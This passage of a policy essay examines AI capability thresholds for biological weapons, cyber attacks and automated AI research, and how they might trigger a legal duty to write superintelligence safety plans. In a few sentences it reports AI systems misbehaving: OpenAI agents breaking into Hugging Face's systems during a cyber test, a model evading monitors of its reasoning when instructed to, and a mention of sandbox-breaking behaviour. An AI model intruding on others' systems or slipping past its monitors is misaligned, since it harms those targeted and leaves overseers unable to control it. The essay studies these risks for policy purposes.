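The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks: measuring out liquids, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus, and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

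The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). In the group with models, 4 of 77 people did (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

Participants with models did better on other measures. Of these participants, 68.8 percent grew cells successfully, against 55.3 percent of those without models (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

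Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that access to models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this sort by about 1.4. If their statistical model is right, there is a 95 percent chance that the true multiplier is between 0.74, which would mean that access cuts the success rate by about a quarter, and 2.62 (the 95 percent credible interval).

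So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence either way. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The participants' difficulties may explain why models that beat experts on question sets helped novices so little. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a novice may not know enough to spot a bad answer or ask a better question. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

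We cannot infer from the trial how much a 2026 model would help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models, since newer tools built for biology make fewer mistakes with sequences and people are getting better at using models. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so finishing every task did not show that a participant could make a virus alone.

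The results came out in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic's decision on Opus 4. A regulator who waited for a trial like this before acting would usually get results about a model its developer had already replaced.

### CB-1 reached, CB-2 not

Anthropic changed its approach the same month in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the notes in *Section 2*, this version puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under it. The company went further than "cannot rule out" and concluded that the model had likely crossed CB-1, because it could give specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time.

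The harder decisions since then have been about CB-2. In June, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) that Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold. But it called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". On 1 September it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for that decision and found that the decision depended mostly on evaluations carried out by people. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May.

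Three weeks later, Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), which again "treats" the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had disqualified the earlier model from CB-2. Anthropic thinks these weaknesses limit the new model's ability to replace scarce human experts.

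The newest decision concerns Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. The blogger Zvi quotes the results of the expert red-teaming in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams worked on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the rare-earths scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

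That saves a lot of time, but CB-2 requires the model to replace the specialist. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model cites work that is only superficially relevant, overrates the novelty of small variations, and misjudges which technical details matter. It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Zvi agrees, but complains that nobody knows what higher score would have changed the decision, and doubts that this method will detect when a model does cross the threshold.

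Anthropic used stronger language in its October filing for a stock market listing. It wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could meaningfully assist people seeking such weapons, as quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Companies have legal reasons to state risks strongly in these filings, so this is weak evidence about any particular threshold. A better sign that the concern is practical came in September, when Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, as CBS News reported.

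### Is "cannot rule out" a sound rule?

Whether a duty begins can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a law set the threshold at doubling a novice's chance of success, and the only evidence was the pooled estimate from the novice trial. The interval for that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes both no increase and more than a doubling. The duty would not begin if the law required proof that models double the chance, but it would begin if the developer had to rule out a doubling.

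Requiring developers to rule out the danger also gives a developer that wants to avoid the duty a reason to test well. A small, careless trial would give an interval too wide to rule out the danger, so the duty would apply. If the duty applied only when the danger was proven, the same trial would let the developer avoid it.

The rule also starts the duty early. Anthropic would have had to start writing a superintelligence plan in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, giving them 18 and 16 months to work on it by November 2026. Both alarms may have been false for the models of the time, but the trial was too small to settle the question.

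Safeguards set off by false alarms can block harmless work, whereas a duty to write a safety plan would not get in biologists' way. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent because they were stopping too much harmless work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that biology blocks fell by about another 40 percent between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

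No test removes all doubt, so "cannot rule out", read literally, applies to every model. Somebody has to decide how much doubt is enough, and so far the developer has decided. Anthropic's doubts in June 2026 about whether Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-2 threshold look at least as serious as its doubts about Opus 4 a year earlier. Doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards for Opus 4, but for Mythos 5 the company recorded its doubt and judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

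Anthropic did deploy protections aimed at both CB-1 and CB-2, as gentic.news points out, so the verdict may have made little difference to safety. It would matter much more under a planning duty, because a developer that judged the threshold uncrossed would owe no plan. The same article argues that gaps in measurement push developers towards a verdict of "not crossed", and suggests intermediate warning levels that would trigger some duties sooner.

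Anthropic once had something close to a planning duty with this kind of trigger. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would always plan one level ahead. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that when Opus 4 came out under ASL-3, the policy contained no public definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. If that account is right, Anthropic dropped the duty before it reached ASL-3.

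"Cannot rule out" is therefore a good rule for deciding when a developer must write a safety plan, as long as the developer doesn't apply it alone. A law could state how large an effect the developer must exclude and with what confidence, and an outside body could decide whether the tests had excluded it. If there has been no trial of the current model, as is usual, the plan would be required.

### Is a biological threshold a sign of superintelligence?

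There is a good case that a biological-weapons threshold is a poor measure of how close a model is to superintelligence. CB-1 and High concern giving ordinary people knowledge that experts already have, and a model can do that while being much worse than the experts at research. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, yet says in the same card that it remains far from substituting for the company's own researchers. A model can also stay below the threshold for reasons unrelated to its general ability. For example, removing virology from its training data might keep it below the threshold without putting it any further from superintelligence.

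The case for a connection is stronger with CB-2. A model that could replace the world's leading specialists throughout a novel project would match the best humans in at least one difficult field. The weaknesses that keep Mythos 5.2 below the threshold, such as poor judgement about what is new and what matters, would also hold it back in most other sciences. A model that overcame them in biology would probably have overcome them elsewhere.

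But CB-2 could come too late to start a plan. Zvi quotes a November filing in which Anthropic says it has met its threshold for accelerated AI research, based on what it expects from future models. CB-2 had still not been crossed. A law triggered by CB-2 would leave developers with no duty to plan while AI was already speeding up the work that leads to superintelligence. The novice thresholds would avoid this problem, but the leading developers reached the point of precaution in 2025, so a duty tied to those thresholds would require them to write the plan now.

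## Cyber thresholds: OpenAI's Critical designation of GPT-6 Astra

Doubts about biological weapons thresholds tend to last because nobody can safely run the full experiment, but in cybersecurity, testers can point a model at a computer they own and see whether it breaks in. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra this way in the summer of 2026 and went from "cannot rule out" to a firm Critical designation in 25 days. That designation came just under seven months after OpenAI first treated any model as having reached the level below, so better measurement still gave little warning.

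### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cyber ability. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The worry at this level is that the kinds of attack that already happen would become much more common.

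A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With the right tools, it can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't know about, so they have had no time to fix it. A hardened system is one whose makers have deliberately made it difficult to attack.
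- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

At the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before large-scale internal use. At the Critical threshold, the duties apply during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

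OpenAI decides a model's level in stages, not by a single score. It first runs automated tests, each with a preset result that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Specialists can then investigate further. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders accept or reject.

### From February to September

When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it placed the model below the High cyber threshold but predicted that models would soon cross it. OpenAI then planned as though each new model could reach High.

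On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out, the same reasoning it had applied to biology. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, less cautiously called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). Because it treated the model as High, OpenAI applied safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to the advanced capabilities, and enforcement against misuse.

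Six months later, OpenAI tested the unreleased Astra internally for a few days and concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. The company announced this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and began monitoring the model's reasoning whenever it acted as an agent, including during training.

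In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covered. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold.

OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents, during a cyber test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The doubts about Astra therefore explain only part of the slowdown. The largest planned training run resumed on 28 August.

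On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. It judged its safeguards good enough for release and began releasing the model two days later. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) reports that selected organisations got access first. OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned a wider programme for defenders. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model it also rated Critical, to vetted customers. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in Linux.

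### The evidence for Critical

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two zero-days in the process.

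Specialists also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. Irregular, an outside evaluator that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

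This is much firmer evidence than a trial of novices in a laboratory can provide, because another team can rerun an exploit and check whether it works. The definition is still open to dispute, since OpenAI does not state how many systems count as "many" or which are "critical". Its published account describes attacks on one browser and one operating system, and a developer that wanted to avoid the duties could have argued that this fell short of the threshold. A law using this threshold should name the systems, or at least specify their number and type.

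### What became of the halt

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new rules and continued smaller-scale work that did. This may have satisfied the framework, which required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI listed new safeguards on the day it announced its doubts.

Outsiders cannot check whether those safeguards met a Critical standard, because the 2025 framework doesn't set one. Even for High, it requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch objected that this wording would fit any level of danger.

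OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026. Two weeks later, it designated Astra Critical under the old definitions.

This is probably the closest precedent so far for a superintelligence plan. OpenAI knew it would need rules for a more dangerous kind of model and had almost 16 months to write them, but the model arrived before they were ready. OpenAI had stated an expectation, with no deadline or penalty. A law could have required the new rules within, say, four months of the first High model, which would have meant June 2026. OpenAI improvised quickly and, as far as the public evidence shows, competently, but it could do so because people still understood what Astra was doing well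 enough to contain it.

### A 32-step attack

Governments can also test cyber ability without relying on the developer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network and has to explore it, steal passwords and other credentials, move from machine to machine, and extract sensitive data from a protected database. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours.

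The attack has 32 steps, and AISI reports both the average number a model completes and how often it reaches the end. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps fall into nine milestones, which testers can use to score partial progress. A model may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on the cyber range "The Last Ones". Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed another range that no model had solved before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

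Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close together. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent would score 3 or lower in about 27 percent of such tests, and 6 or higher in about 26 percent. If a legal duty began at five completions out of ten, luck would often decide whether it applied. The average number of steps completed is a better early sign, since Opus 4.6 was getting halfway through the list before any model had finished it. But the steps vary in difficulty, so a model that completes half of them may not be close to finishing the rest.

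The range is also easier than the targets in OpenAI's definitions. It has no active defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but AISI cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones. A model could therefore finish all 32 steps without reaching Critical or even High.

### How fast the ability grows

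AISI measures the pace with a separate set of shorter tasks, such as finding a flaw in a single program. It estimates how long each would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, that was a task that would take an expert 16 minutes. METR does something similar for software engineering.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, based on the trend since late 2024. The new estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

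The uncertainty comes partly from the test itself. The longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens, which keeps results comparable over the years. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a task length. A separate study by Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Because its method differs, the study supports the general pace better than the exact figure.

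### Cyber ability and superintelligence

Cyber ability seems to be a better guide to general progress than knowledge of viruses. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks cyber ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of improvements in programming and autonomy. AI research needs both. But hacking gives a model unusually clear feedback, because an attack either works or fails, so a model could become superb at it while remaining a poor judge of which scientific questions are worth asking. A developer can also train a specialised model to be even better at hacking.

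The more important connection is containment, because a plan for superintelligence would almost certainly rely on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring. OpenAI warns that a model with High cyber ability and the ability to act alone for long periods might bypass both, which would compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. Astra adds to this concern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to, although it breaks safety restrictions less often overall.

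A superintelligence plan should therefore be in operation by the time a model reaches Critical, and writing should begin at High or earlier. Starting at High would have given OpenAI less than seven months, which is not enough for a plan that takes ten. A halt by the leading developer might not add much time either. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier.

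### How far below to set the alarm

One way to get more time is to set an alert level, a lower test result at which preparation must begin. Karnofsky's buffer is the same idea. Google DeepMind (2025) builds it into its framework, which defines Critical Capability Levels for the most serious threats. The company runs early-warning evaluations and applies safety and security measures before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas.

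The right margin depends on how fast the ability is growing. If the length of task a model can manage doubles every D months, and developers need W months of warning, the alert level must be lower than the threshold by a factor of:

margin = 2^(W ÷ D)

The table uses AISI's two estimates and a hypothetical doubling time of 3 months, since newer models have exceeded both.

| Warning needed | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 3 months |
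|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7x | 2.4x | 4x |
| 13 months | 3.1x | 6.8x | 20x |
| 24 months | 8x | 34x | 256x |

Thirteen months would cover the earlier example of three months of testing and ten of planning. If the dangerous threshold were a 12-hour task, the alert level would be a task of just under 4 hours at the slowest rate, about 1 hour 45 minutes at the middle one, and about 36 minutes at the fastest.

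An outdated estimate of the pace can leave too little warning. A legislator who relied on AISI's figure from November 2025 would have set the alert level 3.1 times below the threshold. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the threshold would be reached only 7.6 months after the alert, so the plan would be more than five months late. It would be safer for the law to specify the required warning time in months and let a body such as AISI recalculate the alert level as its estimates change.

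The formula also assumes that capability grows smoothly, but it can jump from one model to the next. If a regulator had set an alert level of 50 and a threshold of 80 on Irregular's challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 34, would have triggered neither, and Astra, which scored 86, would have passed both at once. Developers would have to test intermediate versions during training to detect when a model passes the alert level. OpenAI commits to this only when its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release.

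Low alert levels are easier to measure. AISI can distinguish a model that manages half-hour tasks from one that manages two-hour tasks, but it can barely rank models that complete every task in its suite. Low levels also produce more false alarms, but these are tolerable when an alert triggers a duty to plan. Mythos Preview would already have triggered the alert for cyber, since it passed all three alert levels in the 12-hour example and the 12-hour threshold itself.

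## Automated AI research: the acceleration thresholds in company frameworks

An alert level gives the intended warning only if AI progress continues at the pace people assumed when they set it. A model that is good at AI research speeds up progress by helping its developer build the next model sooner, and the next model helps more. This leaves less time for planning than the alert level was meant to provide. For this reason, many people in the field regard automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, as the trigger closest to superintelligence.

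The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is based on the worry that automated AI research alone could make every other threat the company tracks develop very quickly. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. He thought this acceleration could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems if left unchecked.

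### How a speed-up compounds

Suppose a dangerous model is four research steps away and each step would take 6 months at today's speed. Suppose also that each completed step improves AI enough to double the speed of research.

| Step | Speed of research | Time the step takes | Total time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1x | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 2x | 3 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 4x | 1.5 months | 10.5 months |
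| 4 | 8x | 0.75 months | 11.25 months |

The danger arrives after 11.25 months instead of 24. A trigger set at double the original speed is met at month 6, when 5.25 months remain. A developer that expected research to stay at that speed would think it had 9 months, because three steps of 3 months each were left. If evaluators wanted to watch the doubled speed for 3 months before declaring the trigger met, only 2.25 months would remain. A plan that takes 10 months would have to start by the second month, before research had sped up.

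The example assumes that the steps are equally hard, but research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. If each step took twice as much research as the one before, the doublings in speed would only offset the extra work, so each step would still take 6 months and the danger would still be 24 months away. A shortage of chips for experiments could also cancel the gains. So someone can accept that AI is speeding up researchers' work and still doubt that progress will keep accelerating.

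METR looked for such obstacles at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But METR was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work.

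### Three companies' thresholds

Only six of the 12 company frameworks compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covered automated AI research as of December 2025. Meta's, for example, covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. A law that relied on companies' own thresholds would not have covered automated AI research at the six companies without one.

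Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic clarified its wording in April 2026, and Google published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) the same month. OpenAI's definitions are a year older. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework that contains them as the foundation of its approach, but by August it was rewriting that framework.

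| | AI progress has sped up | AI can do researchers' work | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the rate they would without AI's help, and automation plausibly explains much of the doubling | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of 5 | A list of security, monitoring and alignment projects, with public reports |
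| OpenAI | Critical: a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Critical: an agent that is a superhuman research scientist. High: help equal to giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost | A safety case before public release or high-risk internal use, and stronger security |

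A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The companies' thresholds for faster progress would be reached at very different times. Anthropic's is a doubling, OpenAI's is a fivefold speed-up, and Google gives no number. In the worked example, research doubles its speed at month 6 but doesn't pass five times its old speed until month 10.5, about three weeks before the danger arrives. OpenAI also requires the speed-up to last for several months, so this condition could not be met in time. Its alternative condition, the superhuman research scientist, is meant to give earlier warning. But *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never explains how such an agent would differ from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks.

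Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which would probably take more than doubling every researcher's productivity. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a combined ninefold increase. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which requires an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic (2026) reworded the threshold partly because readers could have taken the earlier version to mean researchers' productivity.

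Google must judge the risk acceptable before it releases a model that has met one of these thresholds or uses it internally in a high-risk way. But its rule about deployment safeguards doesn't apply to further development. This gap matters because the danger in automated research comes mainly from the next model, which Google could go on training. Google also recommends very strong security for a model that can fully automate its research teams, while stressing that the whole industry would have to adopt it.

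These thresholds are easier to assess than the ones for weapons in one respect. A developer testing for weapons knowledge has to worry that an attacker will try harder than its testers did, but Google points out that nobody else is likely to put much more effort than Google into using its models for AI research. Google can therefore look at how much the models have sped up its own work, as well as at test scores.

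### What the companies measure

The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is a large change in how programmers work, but it is weak evidence about the pace of research. Some of that code would have taken a person minutes to write, and some was probably written only because AI made it so easy.

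Another measure is a test of how much faster a model can make training code run. Anthropic's models have gone from a speed-up of about 3x to about 52x. The test gives a model a clear goal and quick feedback, which a researcher doesn't have when choosing which of ten ideas deserves a month of computer time.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover all of the company's AI research and development. It estimates the share of this work that Claude "leads" under human supervision, which rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. This is more useful than the share of code, because leading a piece of work involves more than writing code. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If a legal duty depended on the index, ratings from the company's own models would help determine whether it had to produce a safety plan.

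In September OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". Under human direction, the system does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. More than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks it completed successfully still needed someone to intervene. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI is aiming to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning. OpenAI's definition of High doesn't establish whether such an intern is as valuable as a mid-career engineer.

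There is also evidence that the hardest parts of research remain hard to automate. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the agents' results in both cases. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models have since been released. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, though its models were improving on other tests.

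Staff surveys give by far the largest estimates. In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, the average estimate from users of the most capable internal model was that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

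### Why twelve times the output isn't twelve times the progress

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Half of that time is coding and analysis, which AI makes 12 times faster. The other half is waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next, which AI doesn't speed up. The project then takes 50 ÷ 12 + 50 = about 54 days, so it finishes 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI did the coding and analysis instantly, the project would still take 50 days, so the speed-up can't exceed 2x.

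In this example, the same laboratory would produce three different figures. A researcher could truthfully report being 12 times as productive at her current work, a measure of task share would show AI doing half the project, and the company would finish projects a little less than twice as fast.

Finished projects don't translate directly into better models either. If researchers start with their best ideas, the extra projects that AI makes possible will be worth less than those they would have done anyway. The projects may also compete for the same chips. But a gain that looks small can matter a lot if AI speeds up the step that was delaying all the others.

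Measures of overall progress avoid these problems because they track how fast the models improve. But faster improvement doesn't prove that AI caused it. The developer may have hired more researchers, bought more chips, or had an unusually good idea. Measuring AI's contribution requires estimating how fast the models would have improved without it, because there is no identical company working without AI to compare against.

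### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt so far ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to interview around 15 Anthropic employees and study internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

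The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

The result depends heavily on choices that analysts could reasonably make differently. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from other developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

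The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look fast by comparison. But if AI takes over more kinds of research, the pace may rise further, and the index would then understate future progress.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic's threshold compares actual progress with what would have happened without AI's help. The pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, and if the 80 percent is taken literally, AI contributed 0.72 of that 0.9 increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18, so AI would have raised it by a factor of 1.9 ÷ 1.18 = 1.6, well short of a doubling. At the top of METR's interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives just over 2.

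The second digit of these figures is unreliable. AI was already helping a little in the earlier period, so the true factor is probably somewhat higher than 1.6. But the calculation shows that "twice as fast as before" and "twice as fast as without AI" are different triggers, and a developer could meet the first trigger many months before the second.

Outsiders can check little of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. His concern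 is reasonable, and it would apply to any public trigger based on this kind of evidence. Inspectors with access to the data would have to decide whether the trigger had been met without showing the public how they decided.

A regulator who studied only released models might have seen no acceleration to investigate. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that one could argue from released models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. That argument fails once the models Anthropic was using internally are included. Including them raised the estimate from the 1.7x that Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5 to METR's 1.9x.

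### The determination of 10 November

Anthropic's position changed several times in 2026. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it decided that the model had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. In its August risk report, it put the acceleration of AI research at less than 2x. When it released Opus 5.5 in September, it estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5x and found no sustained doubling.

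METR disputed how firmly Anthropic could say that it had not crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives METR's calculation that figures in the unredacted report implied an acceleration of 1.97x. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the October evidence and the policy that the company now appeared to have crossed it.

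So a few specialists with similar information disagreed about whether Anthropic had met its own threshold. The threshold is hard to measure, less because of careless wording than because the question is difficult. A legal duty needs a cutoff, even though accelerations of 1.97x and 2x are the same for every practical purpose.

Anthropic's position then changed faster in the filings for its stock market listing than in its policy documents. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, citing expected future models and its overall rate of progress.

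The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's policy counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes, so an expected doubling can meet the threshold before any particular model does.

That clause is valuable for a superintelligence plan. Benchmarks reflect the quality of the research behind current models, and most of that research was done months earlier. A trigger that waited until two years of progress had been measured within one year would lose much of the warning time. The drawback is that only Anthropic has the forecasts. It did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts of this kind but could not describe them publicly.

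Investors may also have influenced the wording. There are legal reasons to state risks strongly in such filings, and Anthropic may not mind investors hearing that its research has doubled its pace. There is no evidence that either consideration was decisive, but an outside body's assessment would be easier to trust, whatever it concluded.

### What Anthropic now has to do

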